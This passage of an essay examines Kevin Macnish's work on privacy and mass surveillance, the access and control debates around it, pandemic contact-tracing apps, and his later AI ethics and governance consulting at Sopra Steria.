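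Macnish calls the argument about privacy a red herring because agencies can readily answer that they read only a few people's messages and have good reason to. They cannot use that answer against a complaint about insecurity and risk. His position was consistent with his evidence to the Commons committee in 2014.

### When a machine does the reading

The 2018 paper leaves open the large question of whether a software search counts as access to data. Macnish had assumed that only humans read the data, but according to Snowden's documents the agencies used software to search it for key words and phrases. If such a search counts as access, then even on Macnish's own account the agencies had grossly violated the privacy of everyone whose data the software searched, presumably everyone whose data they collected.

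In *Mass Surveillance*, Macnish (2020) argues that automated systems that lack understanding cannot diminish privacy by themselves, because he defines a loss of informational privacy as actual access to private information by someone who can understand what it means. He still calls mass surveillance "deeply problematic", but thinks its other problems are more serious than the loss of privacy. The paper's keywords include the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle thought that a computer running a program understands no more than this man does.

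The position fits Macnish's earlier view that restricting what a camera operator sees protects privacy, even though the computer still sees everyone. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, reach the same conclusion from a theory of why privacy matters. They argue that people care how others see them and manage this by choosing what to reveal to whom. They think AI systems are more like a neighbour's cat than like the neighbour. The cat may watch someone all day without affecting how others see that person, because it attaches no meaning to what it sees, whereas the neighbour would.

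Such systems can still do serious damage. Elliott and Soifer mention an algorithm that uses someone's data to calculate a credit rating, which prevents that person from getting a mortgage. They also report an example of Macnish's, in which a robot detects that somebody has broken a law and starts legal action without any human forming an opinion of the offender. Both cases harm the person's security but not, in Elliott and Soifer's sense, their privacy.

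They also quote Macnish's definition of mass surveillance as automated collection and processing that ignores whether the people concerned are liable to it. By this definition, mass surveillance disregards his principle of discrimination, so he had an objection to it that did not depend on privacy.

The cat analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a cat can't tell its owner what it saw, while surveillance software is built to report to people. If an official uses a program to list the employees who are seeing a psychotherapist, the official learns something private about each of them without opening a message. Macnish can accept this, since he says only that machines cannot diminish privacy by themselves. But counting the messages that analysts open will then underestimate the privacy people lose, and the error will grow as the software gets better at summarising.

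The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) makes a related distinction between surveillance and spying. In his account, surveillance was once done manually on individuals and is now done automatically on a mass scale. Spying, such as tapping a telephone, still needs someone to listen and make sense of what people say, which has limited how many people a state can spy on. If software can do the listening, that limit disappears, whether or not the software understands anything in Searle's sense.

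In a response to a consultation on bulk powers, the civil rights group Liberty (2018) said British ministers had argued that bulk interception isn't intrusive if machines carry it out. Liberty called this reasoning "profoundly concerning" and objected that the state was intercepting billions of communications a day without any suspicion of the people involved. On Macnish's view, Liberty could keep that objection while giving up the claim that the interception itself takes away privacy.

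### Two defences of control

*Mass Surveillance* appeared in *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance*, a 2020 special issue of the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*. In the next article, Leonhard Menges defended the control account by changing what control means. He accepted that the owner of the unopened diary has lost no privacy. On his version, people have privacy over a fact if, were it to reach anyone, they would be the right kind of source for it. While the diary stays shut, the stranger has learned nothing from it, and the owner can still be the one to tell her.

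Menges borrowed the idea from the debate about free will. Suppose a voter has a device in his brain that would force him to choose a certain candidate if he wavered, but he never wavers and votes for that candidate because he wants to. He couldn't have done otherwise, but the vote still seems to be his own. Similarly, if the diary's owner asks the stranger to read a page, he may be the source of whatever she learns even though he couldn't have stopped her from reading it.

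*Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (Königs, 2022) points out that Menges agrees with Macnish that bulk collection by itself takes away very little privacy. Macnish thinks that confiding in a friend reduces privacy, but Menges, like Inness, thinks it does not. Both rely mostly on intuition for this. Menges also needs an account of what makes someone the right kind of source, and he suggests informed consent as one model. If consent requires understanding, few people who accept Facebook's terms would qualify, and his theory would imply that people lose a great deal of privacy in ordinary commerce.

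Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, defend control more directly. They ask when someone has violated the right to privacy, which is a narrower question than whether a person has less privacy than before. They agree that nobody violates the diary owner's right, but they argue that this is because he left the diary behind himself. To show that the lack of access is not the reason, they imagine a storm that blows a diary out of a bag and a passer-by who picks it up and can't help reading a few lines. The passer-by has had access to the diary without violating anyone's rights.

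Macnish can accept the storm example because he claims that a violation of privacy requires access, which is consistent with there being access without a violation. He says much the same about a pedestrian who overhears a couple through an open window, which in his terms diminishes their privacy without violating it.

In their other example, Smith taps his neighbour Jones's telephone, but Jones is away for several months and never uses it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think Smith has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy, although he has heard nothing. The access account cannot explain this. Macnish would presumably say that Smith, like the spy defeated by loud music, attempted a violation and committed some other wrong. Readers who find that answer too lenient have a reason to prefer the control account, which is all Mainz and Uhrenfeldt claim to offer.

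Their account relies on what they call negative control, the power to stop someone who actually tries to get the information. A violation occurs when a person involuntarily loses that power through actions for which someone is responsible. They reject the power to make others listen as the relevant kind of control, because a man who insists on describing his sex life to a colleague suffers no violation when the colleague covers his ears. They also reject freedom from anyone's ability to look, because then a neighbour who merely invented an X-ray device would violate the rights of the whole street.

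They then say that the NSA violates people's rights by storing their data, even if no employee ever looks at it. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition. Smith tapped the telephone to listen to Jones, but an agency that stores a million people's records may mean to open only a few hundred of them. It has gained the ability to look at the rest but has not yet tried to, like the neighbour with the X-ray device. Their conclusion follows only if collecting data already counts as trying to get at what it contains.

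### Does the definition matter?

Königs, who had edited the special issue, doubts that much depends on this dispute. He points out that Macnish insists in a title that defining privacy matters, but then argues that bulk collection is wrong whichever definition is correct. Königs proposes speaking of "access privacy" and "control privacy" and asking instead what the harm is. He shares Macnish's sense of how people use the word "privacy" and agrees that being read by a machine that lacks understanding differs significantly from being read by a person.

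Königs tests the value of control privacy by imagining a state that collects everyone's data but has perfect safeguards. No official will look at the data without authority, no hacker will get in, and the state will never use the data for a bad purpose. He thinks it would be irrational to object to this collection, and he attributes any remaining unease to our experience of real states, none of which has such safeguards.

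The example removes Macnish's second ground because it rules out the risk, but it doesn't fully remove the first. The blackmailer who hasn't read the diary does harm because of what the owner believes. Citizens of the perfect state might distrust its safeguards and so stay at home on the day of a demonstration. Königs could reply that the problem is their mistake, which the state should correct, but citizens would find it hard to tell a government that truthfully calls its surveillance harmless from one that is lying.

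Königs's main worry about real democracies is what governments will do with the data. A state may decay and turn its surveillance against opponents, or use it to enforce laws with excessive penalties. He also argues that existing democracies fall short of the standards that theories of legitimacy set for them, which casts doubt on some of the laws they enforce. Macnish had said little about these problems in 2018. He focused on the person who loses control of information, and treated a state that holds data like a stranger who holds someone's diary.

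Macnish can best defend his title on tactical grounds. An official who defines privacy in terms of access will dismiss a complaint about privacy, but a critic who accepts that definition can still complain about harm. Königs's two terms would work equally well for this.

### Big data and the AI case studies

Macnish's interests were meanwhile widening from the state to companies and elections. He and Jai Galliott edited *Big Data and Democracy* (Macnish and Galliott, 2020), a collection of 15 chapters from Edinburgh University Press. According to PhilPeople, its questions include what is wrong with targeted advertising in political campaigns, whether echo chambers deserve concern, how data collection affects trust in society, and how to hold decision-makers to account as they automate their decisions. The last chapter, by Harald Stelzer and Hristina Veljanova, is about developing an ethical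 compass for big data.

He also studied how organisations deal with the ethics of AI in practice, working with Bernd Stahl, Mark Ryan, Josephina Antoniou, Tilimbe Jiya and, on the first of two papers, Laurence Brooks. The work came out of SHERPA, an EU-funded project that ran from 2018 to 2021 with a budget of 3 million, according to Ryan's PhilPeople profile. SHERPA examined the ethical, social and human rights implications of "smart information systems", its term for AI combined with data analytics.

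Macnish's evidence had mostly come from other people's studies and hypothetical towns, but *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* (2021) reports ten case studies from different fields. It sorts the ethical issues in the academic literature into categories and compares them with what the researchers found in the cases. They analysed the cases qualitatively and grouped individual issues into clusters. The organisations used AI for very different purposes, but their concerns overlapped considerably.

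*Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) examines what organisations do about these issues, because evidence of how they applied the many published principles and guidance for AI was rare and often anecdotal. The organisations in the study knew the debate well and wanted to deal with problems early, but they used only a small part of the range of remedies that academics had proposed.

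Ten cases can show that a problem or a remedy exists, but not how common it is. Organisations that let ethicists study them are probably more interested in ethics than others, so the high awareness the researchers found may not be typical. If even these organisations adopted few remedies, others probably adopted fewer, though a remedy missing from all ten cases may be one that none of them needed.

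In 2022 Macnish, Stahl and two other colleagues proposed a European agency for AI to protect fundamental rights and ethical values. The EU chose a less independent arrangement in its AI Act of 2024. An AI Office inside the European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models, national authorities enforce most of the other rules, and a board of member states' representatives coordinates the authorities' work.

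## Ethics consulting at Sopra Steria, from 2021

At Twente, Macnish had found that organisations used few of the remedies academics proposed for AI's ethical problems. Early in 2021 he joined the British arm of the French technology group Sopra Steria, which sells such remedies. He was its digital ethics consulting manager in October 2022 and still had that title in March 2023. *Dr. Kevin Macnish, Ph.D*, an undated biography on ITSPmagazine's podcast site, lists him as a consulting senior manager. He took over the ethics and sustainability team during 2023, according to Sopra Steria, and has worked with governments, banks and national policing.

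He also helped create the company's internal AI governance board and sits on it. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or state decides how it builds and uses AI. Macnish explains in *Time to take responsibility* that the other members are the chief technical officer, the chief information and security officer, the heads of legal and procurement, and the data protection officer. The board covers a wide range of expertise, but all six members are company officers, so nobody on it represents people outside the company who are affected by its AI.

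Outside the company, Macnish is an ethics expert for the Information Commissioner's Office and a visiting research fellow at Leeds, according to 4TU. 4TU also mentions his work in ethics governance for the European Commission. He used to sit on the IAPP's research advisory board. In his interview with Sopra Steria, he says he has briefed the US Director of National Intelligence on AI ethics.

The same interview describes him as an "advisor" on the EU's code of practice for AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. His role is unclear. According to techUK (2025), a British trade association, independent experts chaired the four groups drafting the code, and more than 1,000 stakeholders took part. The European Commission's timeline includes working group meetings and a survey for participants' comments. Neither account mentions advisors, so Macnish may simply have been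 one of the many participants.

### Surveillance in a pandemic

Macnish kept publishing philosophy after he left university teaching. Macnish and Henschke (2023) collected 12 chapters prompted by Covid-19 in *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency*. In the introduction, they observe that philosophers had mostly studied surveillance as a means of control, whereas the pandemic made many people see it as a form of care, and perhaps even a government's duty. They ask whether a liberal democracy can respond to an emergency without giving up the values it normally protects.

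The editors warn against treating a pandemic like a war. Unlike people, viruses have no intentions and don't respond to rumour or intelligence, so a government fighting a virus may have less reason for secrecy. This doesn't contradict Macnish's earlier work, because he borrowed principles from the just war tradition, not the emergency powers that states claim in wartime.

Several contributors accept that emergency surveillance can be justified. Tom Sorell argues in the opening chapter that the moral case for tracing infections is much stronger than the case for the bulk collection that Snowden exposed, because tracing rests on established science and may save many more lives. He thinks that whether tracing is ethical depends mainly on whether the state can test people accurately and in time, and that if it can't, the app's effect on privacy is secondary.

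Others worry about how the surveillance will end. Henschke calls it "justifiable but abnormal" and wants governments to restore the earlier social norms as well as repeal the policies. That may be difficult, since people easily forget surveillance they cannot see. Katerina Hadjimatheou looks at a different emergency, climate change, and British police plans to use informants and undercover officers against protest groups. She argues that chilling effects harm groups and the people who would have benefited from the protests, as well as individuals.

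Thomsen, who had criticised Macnish's account of proportionality, contributes a chapter against relaxing the standard in emergencies. Suppose surveillance must normally do at least twice as much good as harm, but only one and a half times as much once the good at stake reaches 100 units. A measure that does 90 units of good and 45 of harm passes, while one that does 10 of each fails. Together they do 100 units of good and 55 of harm, which passes under the emergency rule, so the second measure becomes acceptable only because it raises the total to the threshold. Thomsen concludes that one standard should apply at all times. His own standard is more lenient than the example suggests, since it requires only that the good at least equal the harm, and the second measure would therefore pass by itself.

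### Contact-tracing apps and the alternatives

Macnish's own chapter is about contact-tracing apps, chiefly those built on code that Apple and Google developed together. These apps use Bluetooth to record which other users' phones are nearby. If someone tests positive and enters the result, the app alerts people who were close to them in the previous 48 hours. Those people should take a test or isolate for up to 14 days. The records stay on the phones. In a centralised system such as Singapore's, they go to a database that the state usually runs, so officials could see who met whom even if nobody was infected.

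Macnish has no doubt that a fast-spreading and often fatal virus is a just cause for surveillance, but he questions the method. The app misses people who leave their phones at home, and it gives a false alarm when a Perspex screen separates two users. To show how much small errors matter, he imagines a population of 70 million, with 7 million infected and an app that is 95% accurate. He counts 3.5 million false alarms and 350,000 missed cases, which together equal 55% of the number infected. He then says that the app identifies 45% of users accurately.

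This is a mistake. Only the 63 million uninfected people can get false alarms, so 3.15 million would get one, and the app would be correct for 95% of the population, as he assumed at the start. About two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. His concern is more justified when infection is rare. If 1% of people were infected, only about 16% of alerts would be correct.

He fears that people who receive frequent alerts will eventually ignore even the genuine ones. In his 2012 paper on CCTV, he had suggested that camera operators would instead stay attentive if most alerts were false. Operators have training and supervisors, which might explain the difference, but his later view makes the earlier suggestion look riskier.

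Early estimates were that 60% of the population would need to use the apps for them to work, but downloads reached only 35% in Germany, 17% in France and less than 10% in the United States. Macnish asks whether voluntary apps could work at all. Both people at a meeting need the app, so if users are evenly spread, 60% uptake covers 36% of meetings and 35% uptake covers about 12%. The benefit therefore falls faster than uptake, but it doesn't disappear below 60%.

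Whether such an app is proportionate depends on the alternative. Drawing on Henschke's analysis of how people use the word "proportionate", Macnish accepts that the Apple and Google design is proportionate compared with doing nothing, and better than a centralised app. But he thinks public debate ignored methods that didn't involve new technology. He blames "techno-fetishism", the habit of assuming that a technical solution must be best.

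His alternative is to send nurses, teachers, police officers or soldiers door to door every day, in protective equipment, to take temperatures and ask people what they have been doing. Only aggregate figures would go to central government. He points out that South Korean officials visited people in quarantine twice a day, and that his proposed visits would also relieve loneliness. He argues only that the idea deserved discussion, and doesn't claim to have shown that it would be better than the app.

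Visiting everyone is much harder than visiting people in quarantine. If each tester saw 200 people a day, testing Macnish's population of 70 million every day would take 350,000 testers. The visits might also damage privacy more than the app would. On Macnish's access account, a phone that stores Bluetooth contacts doesn't reduce anyone's privacy because it cannot understand them. A police officer who asks where someone went last night does reduce it, because the officer understands the answer. Macnish worries that immigrants who distrust the state will avoid the app, but they may object even more to a soldier visiting their home.

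The proposal also suggests an answer to Marx, who argued in 2014 that in a catastrophic outbreak it was better to monitor everyone than to discriminate. Macnish's testers would monitor everyone. Here he also includes the search for a less harmful method in proportionality, whereas in 2015 he treated it as a separate question of necessity. This brings him closer to Thomsen. In his earlier terms, the app might be proportionate but unnecessary.

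### Scotland and digital identity

Sopra Steria's work for the Scottish Government is an example of ethics consulting for a public client. In 2021 the government said it wanted to make Scotland an "Ethical Digital Nation", where people could trust public services and businesses to respect their privacy and be honest about how they use data. In 2022 an expert group recommended mapping the complicated laws and ethical guidance on digital technology, and creating a National Digital Guardian that the public could turn to when something went wrong.

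The government brought in Sopra Steria to help carry this out. The company described the project in *Sopra Steria supporting the Scottish Government’s aspirations to becoming an Ethical Digital* (techUK, 2024). The ethics and sustainability practice, which Macnish leads, spent 12 weeks doing research and holding interviews and meetings across several government directorates. It mapped regulations and good practice, explored what a guardian might do, and produced a prioritised action plan.

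The government said that the work had allowed it "to consider a prioritised action plan with tangible outcomes". Sopra Steria expects the plan to help people in Scotland understand their rights better and know where to seek redress. The plan is the only documented result, as the company reports no appointment of a guardian and no measured change in public trust.

Macnish dealt with trust more directly in a talk on digital identity at a London conference in October 2022. According to Biometric Update's *‘Ethics by design’ to ensure trust in digital identity*, he began with three "horror stories". The first was the identity scheme that Jacobus Lentz devised in the occupied Netherlands, which was so efficient that the Nazis killed a higher proportion of Jews there than in other occupied countries. The second was the World Bank's promotion of digital identity in poorer countries, which researchers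 at New York University had criticised. The third was Cambridge Analytica, which used people's Facebook data to target political advertising.

He told the audience that he was not against digital identity. He said that, like money, it is useful for what people can do with it, so its designers should first decide what it is for. He distinguished trust in an organisation's competence, such as its ability to prevent leaks, from moral trust that it will use data for the right ends. He also warned that digital schemes could exclude the seven million people in Britain who struggle to prove their identity, and the tenth of the population without a smartphone.

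In the Dutch case, Lentz's scheme was deadly because it worked well, so competence is not enough. The case also exposes a problem with moral trust, since people who trust the present holder of a register can't know who will control it in 20 years. Designers can reduce that danger by collecting less data, which protects people even if their trust is misplaced.

Macnish's remedy was "ethics by design", or considering ethics from the beginning of a project. In *Why technology must now be ethical by design*, Macnish (2023) recommends ethical impact assessments, in which the people planning a product answer questions about the good and harm it might do. He says they should consult users at every stage and keep checking the product's effects after its release. The later checks matter because of the Collingridge dilemma, which he and Henschke describe in their book. Nobody can foresee all the effects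 of a technology before people use it, and once they do, it is often too late to reverse those effects.

### From principles to practice in AI

Macnish describes his job as asking the right questions and helping clients find better answers. He rejects the idea that ethics holds back innovation. In his interview with Sopra Steria, he cites seatbelts, blind spot indicators and adaptive cruise control as improvements that came from ethical concerns, and asks whether biased AI is better than the alternative. Seatbelts show that safety can improve a product, but governments had to make them compulsory, so the example supports regulation at least as well as voluntary ethics.

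His main influence is the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that organisations must earn trust through transparency and responsibility. Macnish takes from her the importance of giving reasons. People who develop or use a technology should be able to justify what they do with it, and users should understand how it reaches decisions and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Large language models are a problem for this view because nobody can fully explain their output. Macnish raises the problem himself in *Time to take responsibility*, his account of a panel on AI governance that he chaired in October 2024. He argues that principles give no guidance when two conflict, and that companies must balance explainability against profit and their tolerance for risk, while staying ethical and within the law. He asks whether people should stop using ChatGPT and Claude because they are not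 fully explainable, and evidently expects the answer no.

One way to reconcile the two positions is to require the organisation to justify its use of the model, instead of explaining each output. A company can explain why it uses a chatbot to draft letters, and who checks them, without explaining every word. This works less well when a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, because the applicant wants to know why they were refused, and the bank's reason for buying the software doesn't explain that.

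Macnish applies the same approach to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. When he wrote *Agentic AI is coming, but is your business ready?*, the best-known agents were Operator, from OpenAI, and Manus, from the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, and neither was ready to buy a flight. He explains that an assistant summarises a meeting, while an agent arranges it, resolves diary clashes, writes the minutes and acts on them.

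He thinks banning AI agents would fail, because employees whose companies ban generative AI already use it on their phones, where nobody oversees it and confidential material can leak. He recommends small trials and oversight by people from across the organisation, using existing frameworks such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He also says customers and employees must be able to get past the machine to a person, especially over something like a payroll error.

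This is sensible advice about organisation, but it leaves out the central question of his CCTV paper, which was what a machine should decide and what a person should. He doesn't say which of an agent's actions should need human approval. He also tells leaders to reassure employees that their jobs are not at risk. An employer who can't be sure of that should not promise it, especially if trust has to be earned, as O'Neill argues.

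### The commercial interest in ethics

A company that sells ethics advice benefits if clients believe ethics is good for business. Macnish's article on agents ends with an invitation to register for Sopra Steria's AI Maturity Assessment. Sopra Steria's *Why AI governance is critical*, the British version of his article on the panel, lists competitive advantage among its main points and gives his email address for readers who want to know more.

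He does not address this conflict of interest in these articles, though he is open about the commercial reasoning. He writes that managers may be unable to justify paying for AI governance where no law requires it, so he points out that certification can help a supplier stand out. He adds that the call to respect human rights is universal, even for companies the AI Act does not cover. He has also discussed his trade on his podcast, *Getting Technology Right*. One episode, ITSPmagazine's *A conversation with Jim Baxter, IDEA Centre Professional Ethics Consultancy Team Leader*, covers why clients hire ethics consultants.

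The conclusion may be right despite Macnish's interest in it, since biased software can bring fines and lose customers. But the argument from competitive advantage gives a company no reason to act well in the harder cases, where doing the right thing costs money and brings no advantage. Macnish needs the argument from human rights for those cases, and he gives it much less space.

Macnish sometimes advises clients to buy less. In the article on agents, he warns that vendors may relabel chatbots as agents, and tells readers to keep a chatbot if it meets their needs. In his chapter on contact tracing, published while he worked for a technology company, he criticises the assumption that new technology is the best response to a crisis. Neither example is strong evidence of his independence, because a consultancy can charge for advice whichever product the client chooses.

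### His present post

Macnish's latest post confirmed by reliable sources is head of ethics and sustainability consulting at Sopra Steria. The Org, an online staff directory, lists him as associate director for AI governance, but the only current employer it names is Sopra Steria, where it says he leads the consultancy on responsible and sustainable AI. The different title alone does not establish that he has moved.

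At the time of his Sopra Steria interview, Macnish was working on a book called *AI and Democracy*. His biography on The Org lists three books, the same number he had published by the end of 2023, so the new one had probably not come out when the biography was written.
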